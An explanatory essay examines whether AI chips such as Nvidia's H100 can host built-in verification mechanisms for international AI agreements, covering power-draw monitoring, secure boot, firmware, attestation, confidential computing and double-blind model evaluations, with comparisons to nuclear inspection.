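# Using general-purpose AI chips as a platform for built-in verification mechanisms

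## What AI chips are and why inspectors cannot see what they have computed

AI chips are processors suited to the very large parallel calculations behind modern artificial intelligence. Developers buy them by the thousand, and the United States restricts exports of the most capable ones. Since about 2023, researchers on AI governance have also proposed using the chips for verification. A chip could carry a built-in mechanism, a security or verification function in its circuits or low-level software, that lets an outside party learn where the chip is, what it has computed or whether its owner has permission to run it. Many of the proposals concern agreements between rival states, such as a limit on AI training that the United States and China might both accept. The argument for these proposals starts from a comparison with nuclear arms control, where inspectors can learn a good deal about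 a state's conduct from the uranium itself.

### Chips, clusters and the two parties to verification

An AI chip, or accelerator, is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, a job that breaks down into many small sums that a processor can do side by side. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic in far larger quantities. The unit of size is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, has a peak rate of 312 trillion such operations a second in the 16-bit formats common in AI work, according to the figures in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

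The owner's software determines what the chip does with this capacity. The same A100 can train a language model, answer a chatbot's users or simulate the weather, and each such job is called a workload. Two workloads matter most for rules on AI. In training, the chip passes data through a model (the forward pass), works backwards to find how each of the model's parameters should change, and updates them. In inference, the finished model answers its users, which requires only the forward pass. The owner's software runs on top of firmware, the low-level software on the chip's own control processors, which the manufacturer can often update after the sale.

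A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. One A100 chip running at its peak rate would need roughly a century to reach that limit. A thousand of them would need about 37 days, and somewhat longer in practice, because chips rarely run at their peak. Developers therefore link thousands of chips through fast networks into a cluster. Each chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before the next step begins. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this cycle repeats about once a second in large training runs, and each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes.

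Verification involves a prover, whose chips are being examined, and a verifier, who wants assurance about them. The prover might be a state or a company that operates a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations. The paper assumes a prover with the resources of a state and a motive to cheat.

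*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifier must check that the workloads the prover declares comply with the rule, and that there are no undeclared workloads, either in the spare capacity of a known data centre or in a hidden one. The verifier must do both without exposing the prover's models, data and code, since a rival who obtained those through an inspection would gain more than the agreement was worth.

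### The comparison with nuclear inspection

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews half a century of nuclear inspections for lessons that might help negotiators of an AI treaty. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check those declarations on site, using measurements and surveillance.

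Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium to determine how far a plant has enriched it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a much higher share than a power reactor does. Enrichment centrifuges also scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect some distance away. The IAEA sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles of human origin at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

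Much of this carries over to chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 taxonomy of the field, describes both uranium and advanced chips as dual-use, expensive, countable and dependent on a narrow supply chain. The supply chain for chips is even narrower than the one for uranium. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A verifier is therefore in a fairly good position to find out how many chips a state has.

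The likeness ends when inspectors try to establish what the chips have done. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that an inspector in a data centre would struggle to tell chips that had done permitted work from chips that had done forbidden work. A calculation switches transistors on and off but leaves them unchanged. It produces numbers in memory, which the owner can copy elsewhere and erase. After a forbidden training run, the chip looks like any other chip of its type. Baker had already noted that AI has no obvious counterpart to particle sampling, and that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify how anyone used a piece of information technology.

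A second difference is that nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around a state's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They can estimate this from the state's stockpile and centrifuges. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse see no equivalent for AI, because there is no mature science of how capabilities improve, and new ones can appear with little warning.

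*AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes pausing AI development at a level from which a cheater would need an estimated two to three years to reach dangerous systems. The margin is wide so that even a bad estimate would leave about a year. The essay also explains that estimates go wrong because an AI model helps researchers build its successor, whereas a pound of enriched uranium doesn't speed up the enrichment of the next pound.

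The economist Li Gan models the idea formally in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a rival six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up when both sides pause. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because both sides have kept installing chips. Gan assumed most of the parameters, so the figures are illustrative, but the catch-up time would shrink with any steady growth in computing power. Some parts of the interval can also be measured. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months.

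AI has a breakout time, but it is hard to estimate and likely to shrink. An inspection schedule that was adequate when the parties signed might be too infrequent two years later, and more visits are hard to obtain. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

### The argument in six premises

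Ammann, a technical specialist at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Hastings-Woodhouse, an independent writer, published their article in June 2025. They argue that states will limit their own AI programmes only if they can check that their rivals do the same. Arms control does this by monitoring an essential ingredient, such as uranium, and the closest equivalent in AI is computing power. Visits to data centres will not show how the owner has used that computing power, they say, and nobody knows how often the visits should take place. But AI chips are "general-purpose computing devices", meaning that they are programmable, so designers can build verification into the hardware, where it can run continuously and might even block a forbidden computation before it happens. Ammann is also a co-author of one of the main designs for such hardware, so the article is partly a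 case for a particular project.

In Baker's earlier, more cautious version, states would require built-in mechanisms in the chips that large-scale AI development relies on, verify that the mechanisms are present and intact, and only then rely on them. One example is a log of the chip's activity that would show signs of any interference. Inspectors would still examine the chip, which they can see, but would rely on the log to learn what it had computed. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would mostly be of a kind that nuclear arms control has managed. The considerable preparation needed consists of developing secure, private and affordable methods of checking chips, and setting up a first, incomplete inspection system that states could strengthen later.

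The nuclear record only partly supports this optimism. The strongest inspection systems have had no known major failure, but a weaker predecessor missed Iraq's weapons programme, parts of which operated in buildings next to declared sites. A state that kept a stock of chips outside the system would exploit the same weakness, however well the mechanisms in its declared chips worked. The political setting has also worsened since Baker wrote. New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia verified each other's arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor (AMC Insights, 2026).

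Both versions leave several steps unstated. Written out, the argument needs six premises:

1. Inspection from outside the chip falls short. This is false if site visits, chip counts and outside measurements already tell the verifier whether the prover is keeping the rule.
2. An AI chip can run verification functions. This is false if the functions need circuits that makers cannot add, or if they slow the chip more than its users will bear.
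3. The chip's owner cannot defeat those functions unnoticed. This is false if someone with the chip in hand, and a state's laboratories to work in, can forge its records without leaving signs.
4. What the functions record bears on the rule. This is false if a permitted and a forbidden workload can produce the same record.
5. All parties can accept the mechanisms. This is false if a state expects them to leak its secrets, or to give a rival the power to switch off its chips.
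6. The mechanisms do better than other means, or come sooner. This is false if inspectors, informants or separate devices can give the same assurance earlier or at lower cost.

The argument fails if any premise fails, although a premise may hold for one rule but not another, or against a smuggler but not a state. Experts disagree widely about premises 2 and 3. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for mechanisms useful between states, to "total impossibility".

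### Does inspection from outside fall short?

Computation leaves physical traces, because every operation uses energy and the current that a chip draws varies with its work. The statement on which Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse base the first premise, that "computations do not leave physical traces", is therefore wrong if taken literally. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. It recognised training mainly by the quieter, distinctive electrical pattern that appears when the chip updates the model's parameters.

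The statement is right about what remains afterwards. Uranium stays enriched, but the current is gone when the workload ends, so an inspector who arrives the next day cannot measure it. Outside evidence of this kind exists only if the verifier installed a device beforehand and kept the prover from tampering with it.

How much such a device can establish depends on the rule. Outside measurement does well if the prover declares that a data centre only serves users and never trains. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) compared a chip's current with earlier recordings of its declared work and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The test covered one chip and a small model. It also relied on honest initial recordings, because an operator who trained during the recording session could stop the monitor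 from detecting training without setting off any alarm. At the scale of a whole facility, a power meter should also show the once-a-second rhythm of a cluster in training. Kimpson and colleagues found this in simulated data, but the meter registers a regular schedule, so other regular workloads could set it off.

A limit on the amount of computation is harder to check. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls, so a few energy-intensive operations can draw the same power as many that use less energy. From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's maximum output in its declared format. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may run in a faster format.) That is an upper bound, but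 a schedule designed to avoid detection still hid at least 0.41 times that maximum output. Measurements this uncertain are close to useless for a treaty with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

Other rules concern what the chips compute. A treaty might require every powerful model to pass agreed safety tests before release. The verifier would then need to know that the model now answering users is the one that passed, which none of these power measurements can show.

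The prover can hide less when the verifier has more access. When Kimpson and colleagues let the verifier re-run the declared work and further restricted the prover, the hidden share fell from 1.16 to 0.059. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace technical mechanisms that do not yet exist. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and re-run samples of the declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust, although Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order".

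Premise 1 is therefore partly a claim about politics. Outside signs are coarse, and they are lost unless someone records them. They may be enough to verify a ban on training at a given site. They are not enough to verify limits on the size of a training run, or rules about which model is running, unless the prover grants a degree of access that rival states have seldom given each other.

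## What "general-purpose" means and how much it supports

Premise 2, that an AI chip can run verification functions, rests on Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's description of AI chips as general-purpose. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes many of the same mechanisms but calls the chips "specialized". Both words are fair. A GPU is specialised compared with a server's central processor, which handles every kind of program, and general compared with a circuit that can only decode video. The larger problem is that "general-purpose" can refer to three separate facts about an AI chip, and only one of them gives the premise much support.

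### Three meanings of the phrase

The arithmetic units are general-purpose because they can run many kinds of workload, including the calculations used for verification. For example, the chip could compute a short fingerprint of the model in its memory, and an inspector could compare it with the fingerprint of a model that had passed a safety test. Any programmable processor with enough memory can compute such a fingerprint. Premise 2 would be uncontroversial if it claimed only that the chip can do the calculation.

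An AI chip also contains small control processors that start it up, allocate its memory and regulate its power. These run firmware that the manufacturer can update after the sale, so it could add a new check without redesigning or remanufacturing the chip.

"General-purpose" can also mean that whoever holds the chip can program it. Customers pay for this freedom, but it makes verification harder. If the verifier supplied a program to count and report the operations in each training run, the owner could delete it, run it only during permitted work, or replace it with one that always reports a harmless number. The chip's flexible arithmetic units would run the replacement as well as the original.

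Premise 2 therefore needs both the control processors and protection from the owner, which "general-purpose" does not describe. The check has to be in a dedicated protected part of the chip, where the owner can neither alter the code nor read the keys. Strictly speaking, keeping the check in place is a matter for premise 3, but a check that the owner can delete using software alone hardly counts as built in. A chip can be programmable without having this protection, and vice versa.

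### What a data-centre GPU already contains

Every Nvidia chip has several embedded microcontrollers, each customised for one application, according to *RISC-V at NVIDIA*, an October 2024 conference keynote by Nvidia vice president Frans Sijstermans. They use RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor can execute. RISC-V International, the body behind the standard, gives a typical figure of 10 to 40 of these cores per chip in its account of the keynote, *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). Some of them run video codecs or memory controllers, and others manage power, resources and security.

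The most useful of these cores for verification is probably the GPU System Processor, or GSP. In older designs, the driver on the server set individual controls inside the GPU. The driver now sends general requests to the GSP, which has full access to the GPU, including the memory controllers, so that it can turn those requests into detailed settings. Nvidia's software for these cores also includes a separation kernel, which divides a processor into isolated partitions that engineers can verify separately. A verification function could in principle run in one partition and ordinary management code in another. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for built-in and attached mechanisms, describes on-chip processors as especially promising because they have direct access to the chip's state and are harder to tamper with, since they share a piece of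 silicon with the arithmetic units.

The security components are less well known, because Nvidia publishes little about them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together a description of the H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU from 2022 to 2024. They modified the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted its traffic with the chip and compared their findings with Nvidia's patents. A Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks Nvidia's digital signature on the GSP's firmware. A second security processor, SEC2, supports confidential computing, which hides a customer's data and code from the operator of the machine. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip, and only SEC2 can read it. Some boards also carry a security chip made by the company Microchip, which checks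 the Foundation Security Processor's own firmware.

Together these components give the H100 a root of trust, the small part of a chip on which its other security claims rest. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that nobody can modify the firmware between loading and the next reset. (Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is its successor.) The owner of an H100 can therefore write any program for the arithmetic units, but only Nvidia can program the control processors, including the GSP. The paper also lists sophisticated physical attacks as outside the design's scope, and a state with the chip in its own laboratory could try them.

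A verifier would want a more definite description of the chip than outsiders can give. In a talk, Nvidia engineers said that the Foundation Security Processor produces the chip's signed reports about itself, but in the company's patents another processor, SEC2, does this. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy unimportant because customers have to trust both processors anyway, but it might matter to a rival state that does not trust Nvidia. The researchers also read all 4.2 million register locations that the GPU exposes to its server. With the confidential mode on, about 99.8 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what each of them does.

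The H100 also has performance counters that could be used to meter computation and enforce a limit on it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. However, engineers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. The paper compares three metering designs and rates reusing these counters as the cheapest and the weakest against a determined adversary. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the full confidential mode disables the counters, because an outsider could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A development mode leaves them on for customers who need to tune their software. At present, then, the chip cannot use these counters to meter its work while fully protecting the customer's secrets. Nvidia could perhaps let only protected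 firmware read the counters, but that would require a design change.

### Where a verification function can live

A designer can add a check to a chip like the H100 in four places. These places differ in who can change the check afterwards and how easily the owner can bypass it.

| Place | Who can change it | Can the maker add it after sale? | What an owner needs to bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuits | Nobody, once the factory has made the chip | No | A design flaw, or a physical attack on the silicon |
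| Read-only code | Nobody, once the factory has made the chip | No | A flaw in the code, or a physical attack |
| Updatable firmware | Whoever holds the signing key, normally the manufacturer | Yes, if the owner installs the update | A software flaw, a stolen signing key, or an older version without the check |
| Software on the host server | The owner | Yes | Permission to edit or delete a file |

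Fixed circuits take up little space on a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for tiny security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that would check a licence before letting nearby circuits work. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The time needed to introduce them is a bigger drawback. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time it takes for new chips to make up most of those in use. Fixed circuits also cannot adapt to changes in the rules or technology. For example, a circuit that counted operations in today's number formats would miss operations in a format introduced later.

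Read-only code, the first instructions a processor runs when it powers up, is as permanent as the circuits, so mistakes in it can't be corrected later. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, a guide to the security processor in the company's phones and computers, Apple has included a separate Boot Monitor since the A13 chip. It keeps certain keys tied to the correct operating system even if the security processor's read-only code has a vulnerability. Apple evidently considers such a flaw likely enough to justify extra hardware.

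The "general-purpose" argument is most useful for updatable firmware, because the manufacturer can add a check to chips that customers already own. CNAS suggests this as a first step for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) requires the chip to reject firmware that the owner has modified, as well as earlier official versions, which the owner could otherwise reinstall to avoid the new restriction. To block those earlier versions, the chip stores the lowest acceptable version number in protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The paper infers from Nvidia's product literature that the H100 has such memory, but could not establish whether enough of it is free to record the licences a chip has used.

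Even with these protections, the owner decides whether an update reaches the chip, because Nvidia bundles the GSP's firmware with its driver and the owner chooses which driver to install. Rollback protection prevents a return to an old version after an upgrade, but it doesn't make the owner upgrade. NVIDIA's driver manual page *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* also describes a setting that makes the driver work without the GSP's firmware. CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date. The manufacturer would have to build in that module at the factory. For chips already sold without one, a firmware check depends on the owner's willingness to install it.

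New firmware can also do only so much with old circuits. Nvidia first tried to offer confidential computing on the A100's generation of chips through firmware alone. This could keep a customer's data secret but not the code, and it could not guarantee that either was free from interference. Full protection required new circuits, which came with the H100. A verification function that needed similar isolation would also require new circuits.

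Software on the host server offers the least protection. Nvidia's driver has one part on the server and another on the GSP, according to a company commit note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Nouveau, an independent open-source driver, replaces the server part but can load Nvidia's firmware for the GSP. Switching from Nvidia's driver to Nouveau would therefore remove any check in the server part, while a check in the GSP's firmware would still run.

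### Protection without generality, and the reverse

Programmability alone does not make a computer a good platform for verification. On an ordinary home computer with no security hardware, someone playing an online game can alter any program, including the one that checks for cheating. CNAS reports that many multiplayer games now work with a Trusted Platform Module, a small piece of security hardware in the player's computer. Game publishers face a mild version of the verifier's problem, and they too rely on a part of the machine that the player cannot easily rewrite.

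SAGE, a research system from 2023, is a partial exception. According to Gu and colleagues, it established a root of trust on a GPU without any change to the GPU's hardware. A protected area inside an Intel central processor acted as the verifier, so SAGE still needed protected hardware in the machine, though not in the AI chip itself.

A chip can also be well protected without being general-purpose. Since 2018 or so, Apple's phones have included a Secure Storage Component, a chip that mainly guards the secrets that unlock the user's data. It has its own read-only code, a unique key, a random number generator and circuits that detect physical tampering. The version that Apple introduced in late 2020 also counts guesses at the passcode. It adds one to the count before it checks a guess, so an attacker can't get uncounted guesses by cutting the power. When the guesses exceed the limit, which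 is ten on an iPhone, it erases the protected secrets. This narrow device enforces the limit even against someone who has the phone and full control of its main processor. Designers could put the same kind of security block in an AI chip that can run trained models but can't train them.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse cite the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a precedent. The iPhone is a general-purpose computer, but the enclave works because Apple separated it from the general-purpose part. The enclave has its own processor, which runs nothing else, so malicious software never shares its core. Its read-only code starts the enclave's operating system only if the system has a valid signature. The enclave generates its unique key internally during manufacture, and even Apple cannot read that key. The enclave's clocks stop if the voltage or clock speed leaves a safe range, as it might during a physical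 attack. Apple's *Hardware security overview* gives the design principle that security hardware should support "limited and discretely defined functions", which leaves an attacker fewer openings.

The Secure Enclave is good evidence that a mass-market chip can contain a protected part. It is weaker evidence that such a part could verify an AI workload, because the enclave does small tasks such as checking a signature, a passcode or a face, whereas a verification mechanism would have to observe the main work of a much larger chip. Face ID on recent iPhones comes closer. Early versions used a neural-network processor inside the enclave, but since the A14 chip, Apple has used the phone's main neural-network processor in a secure mode. A dedicated hardware controller switches this processor between ordinary and secure work and clears its state each time. The same arithmetic units can therefore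 serve both the owner's programs and a protected function, provided that the owner does not control the switch.

The enclave mostly protects the owner's data from other people, although it also stops the owner from running an unauthorised operating system. A verification mechanism would instead produce evidence for somebody else, possibly a foreign government. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts the enclave with the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. A protected part that the owner cannot inspect or change could resemble either one, and a state that buys foreign chips would want to know which of the two it was getting.

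A modest form of premise 2 holds for recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs. They have processors that could run a check and a protected start-up procedure that stops an ordinary owner from rewriting that check. The evidence comes from the H100's particular components, so the conclusion would not apply to a programmable chip that lacked them. However, according to Baker and colleagues, researchers have yet to develop, and chip makers have yet to adopt, dedicated, openly vetted hardware designs for secure boot and confidential computing.

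Generality adds the ability to change the rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want mechanisms that authorised parties can update through firmware, since regulators will learn more about which limits reduce risk. They suggest requiring a quorum of those parties to approve each update. The need for updates is a good reason to put the rule itself in firmware rather than fixed circuits, even if the key and the first instructions are permanent. But the ability to update also makes the signing key extremely valuable, because anyone who obtained enough approvals could remove the check from every chip at once.

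### Why a flexible chip is harder to classify

The flexibility that makes new checks possible also makes it harder to verify what a chip is doing. A verifier who finds a thousand H100s running can't tell from that alone whether they are training AI models or doing climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often a power-based detector would mistake these other workloads for training.

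One response is to make the chips less general. Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the mechanisms that need substantial work in advance. With such chips, a verifier could learn much just by identifying the type of chip. They could still contribute to training, because developers now use a lot of inference to generate answers that the model learns from. Buyers could also no longer move chips freely between jobs as demand changed, and many would presumably pay less for them.

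Programmability also lets the owner disguise the work. The same calculation can be coded in many ways, and an owner who wants to cheat can choose one that resembles a permitted workload. Baker and colleagues treat detecting such disguises as an open research problem, even when the verifier can trust the chip's system software and that software has access to both the code and the memory. Even if a check on the GSP had access to every number in the GPU, the verifier might still have to determine whether a long series of matrix multiplications belonged to a weather forecast or a language model.

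## How a chip proves what it is and what firmware it runs

A verifier can rely on a chip's records of its work only if it knows that they come from a real chip running the expected firmware. Recent Nvidia GPUs can show this through attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the code it has started. Nvidia developed the feature for customers who rent machines and want to check them before sending any secrets. Under an AI agreement, the party under suspicion would often be the chip's owner, but attestation would work in much the same way.

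### From the fused key to running firmware

Attestation depends on digital signatures. The signer produces a signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

The secret key in each H100's fuses, called the Device Identity Key, is a private key of this kind. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Counterfeit chips and programs that imitate a GPU can't prove they are genuine, because they have no key with such a certificate. This protection ends if someone extracts the key from the silicon, or if Nvidia loses control of the keys it uses to sign certificates.

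The chip then has to start the right firmware. The Foundation Security Processor's firmware starts first, followed by that of the GPU System Processor (GSP). Gu and colleagues found that the GSP's firmware starts in two stages. The Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature on a small program, which then copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory and checks its signature before starting it.

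This procedure, called secure boot, blocks unsigned firmware, but it can still accept a signed version with a known flaw. It also gives outsiders no evidence of which version started.

To provide that evidence, the GPU measures its firmware by computing hashes, which are short fingerprints of files that change unpredictably if even one bit of the file changes. The GPU combines its fused secret with some of these hashes to derive a second private key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the Device Identity Key. If the firmware covered by those hashes changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key.

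### One exchange between verifier and chip

Suppose a verifier wants to check a single H100. The owner's server carries the messages between the verifier and the chip and may try to interfere with them.

1. **The verifier sends a random number *n*.** The chip must include *n* in what it signs, so the owner cannot replay an answer recorded last month, when the firmware was still in order. If *n* has 256 random bits, the chance that an old answer contains the right number is 1 in 2^256.

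2. **The chip returns its measurements *m* and a signature over *n* and *m*.** On the H100, *m* consists of 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting. If the server changes a single record on the way, the signature no longer matches.

3. **The verifier checks the certificates.** There are five, leading from the attestation key through the Device Identity Key to Nvidia's root certificate. This rules out an owner who signs invented measurements with a home-made key. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete false chain. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, for instance because a key has leaked.

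4. **The verifier compares *m* with reference values.** The report includes the version numbers of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. For those versions, Nvidia publishes signed lists of the hashes that a healthy chip should return. A mismatch exposes a genuine chip in the wrong state. A verifier who wants to exclude an old version can also reject it here, even though its hashes are correct.

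An owner can still try to relay the question, using a server with a tampered GPU to forward *n* to an untampered chip elsewhere and pass back that chip's valid answer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence used in confidential computing. The protected machine creates a new pair of keys when it starts and includes the public key in its signed report. The verifier then encrypts everything it sends with that key, so only the machine that produced the report can read it. The defence is harder to extend to a system with many parts. In a June 2026 conference talk, two Nvidia engineers listed preventing relay and substitution attacks among the open challenges (Nertney and Gilson, 2026).

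This exchange depends heavily on trusting Nvidia. Nvidia's documentation lists three services that support it, one each for verifying reports, supplying reference values and giving the status of certificates. A verifier can run the comparison itself, but it still needs reference values from Nvidia. Most of the firmware is also secret, so a verifier can use a matching hash to confirm that the chip is running the file Nvidia approved, but not to learn what the file does.

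Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds for the software that runs above the firmware. The developer publishes source code that anyone can compile into an identical file with the same hash, so outsiders can read the code that the hash identifies. A rival state would presumably want the same for the GPU's firmware, which no outsider can currently rebuild.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

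Nvidia already offers this kind of integrity check as a routine service through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring product for organisations that run its data-centre GPUs. The product has also attracted interest as a way to locate chips, which is a separate function.

In its announcement, Nvidia describes an agent, a small program that the owner installs on each server. The agent collects temperatures, power use and error reports. It also requests each GPU's measurements, which are signed using certificates stored on the device. The agent sends this evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail that the owner sees on a dashboard. The checks run daily or whenever the owner requests one.

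The verifier does not have to trust the agent to pass on the evidence unaltered, because any change would invalidate the signature. Nvidia has also published the agent's code and says that the agent only reads from the server. The larger weakness is that the owner can choose not to install the agent. Before the launch, Nvidia called the product "an opt-in, customer-installed service". A GPU on a server without the agent produces no result, and the verifier would notice this only if it already knew that the GPU existed.

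At present the verdict goes to the owner, who can download it as a report and pass it on. A treaty verifier would want to choose *n* itself and receive the signed evidence directly. It would probably also want checks at unpredictable times, since a daily check on a known schedule gives the owner hours to run an older signed firmware version and then restore the current one.

Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of GPU but supports attestation on only two, Blackwell and its successor Vera Rubin. On those chips attestation works in ordinary mode, so the owner avoids the slowdown that comes with confidential computing. The third generation, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200. Hopper chips have fused keys and can attest when they run in confidential mode, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't support attestation on them. An agreement that adopted Fleet Intelligence as it stands couldn't use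 it to attest any Hopper chip in service.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Confidential computing, which hides a customer's data and code from the machine's operator, also uses attestation. The customer releases the data only after the machine passes.

The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, which Intel or AMD supplies. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that no software can read. The GPU uses a firewall instead of encryption to stop the server from reading a protected region of its memory. The operator could tap the connection between the processor and the GPU, so both ends encrypt the data they send over it. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 and its driver agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Once the GPU's arithmetic units have used protected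 memory, they can no longer reach memory outside it. Only the circuits that copy data can move results out, and they encrypt the results first.

Attestation also becomes broader. The main processor measures each layer of software before it starts, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A remote party can therefore check the program that will receive its data, as well as the chip and its firmware.

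Two parties who distrust each other can use attestation to run a joint calculation. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short open program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. One of them starts it inside a protected environment, or enclave. Both check that the attested hash matches the agreed program, and then each sends an encrypted balance. In the same way, an AI developer could supply a model's weights (its learned parameters) and an evaluator could supply a secret set of test questions. The evaluator would receive the test results without seeing the weights, and the developer would never see the questions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments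 and outside auditors could use such hardware to run sophisticated evaluations of models they cannot inspect.

The code may be as secret as the data. A developer might not want an evaluator to read the program that runs its model, but the evaluator needs to know that this program won't copy the test questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. Those functions can do arithmetic, for example, but cannot use the network. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden code meets this condition.

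The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, in place of its confidential models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its secret tests. The enclave was an H100 paired with an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud.

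Each organisation first published a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The enclave then attested, received the real model and data over encrypted connections, ran the test and sent the result to the researcher. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

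The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and complete it in an attested H100 enclave. The enclave held no real secrets, so the pilot did not show that they would trust it with any. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 test had not reached the central goal of protecting both parties' confidential assets.

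Google came much closer in August 2026. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model with secret weights, in an H100 enclave on its own cloud. The model answered unpublished prompts from two outside evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

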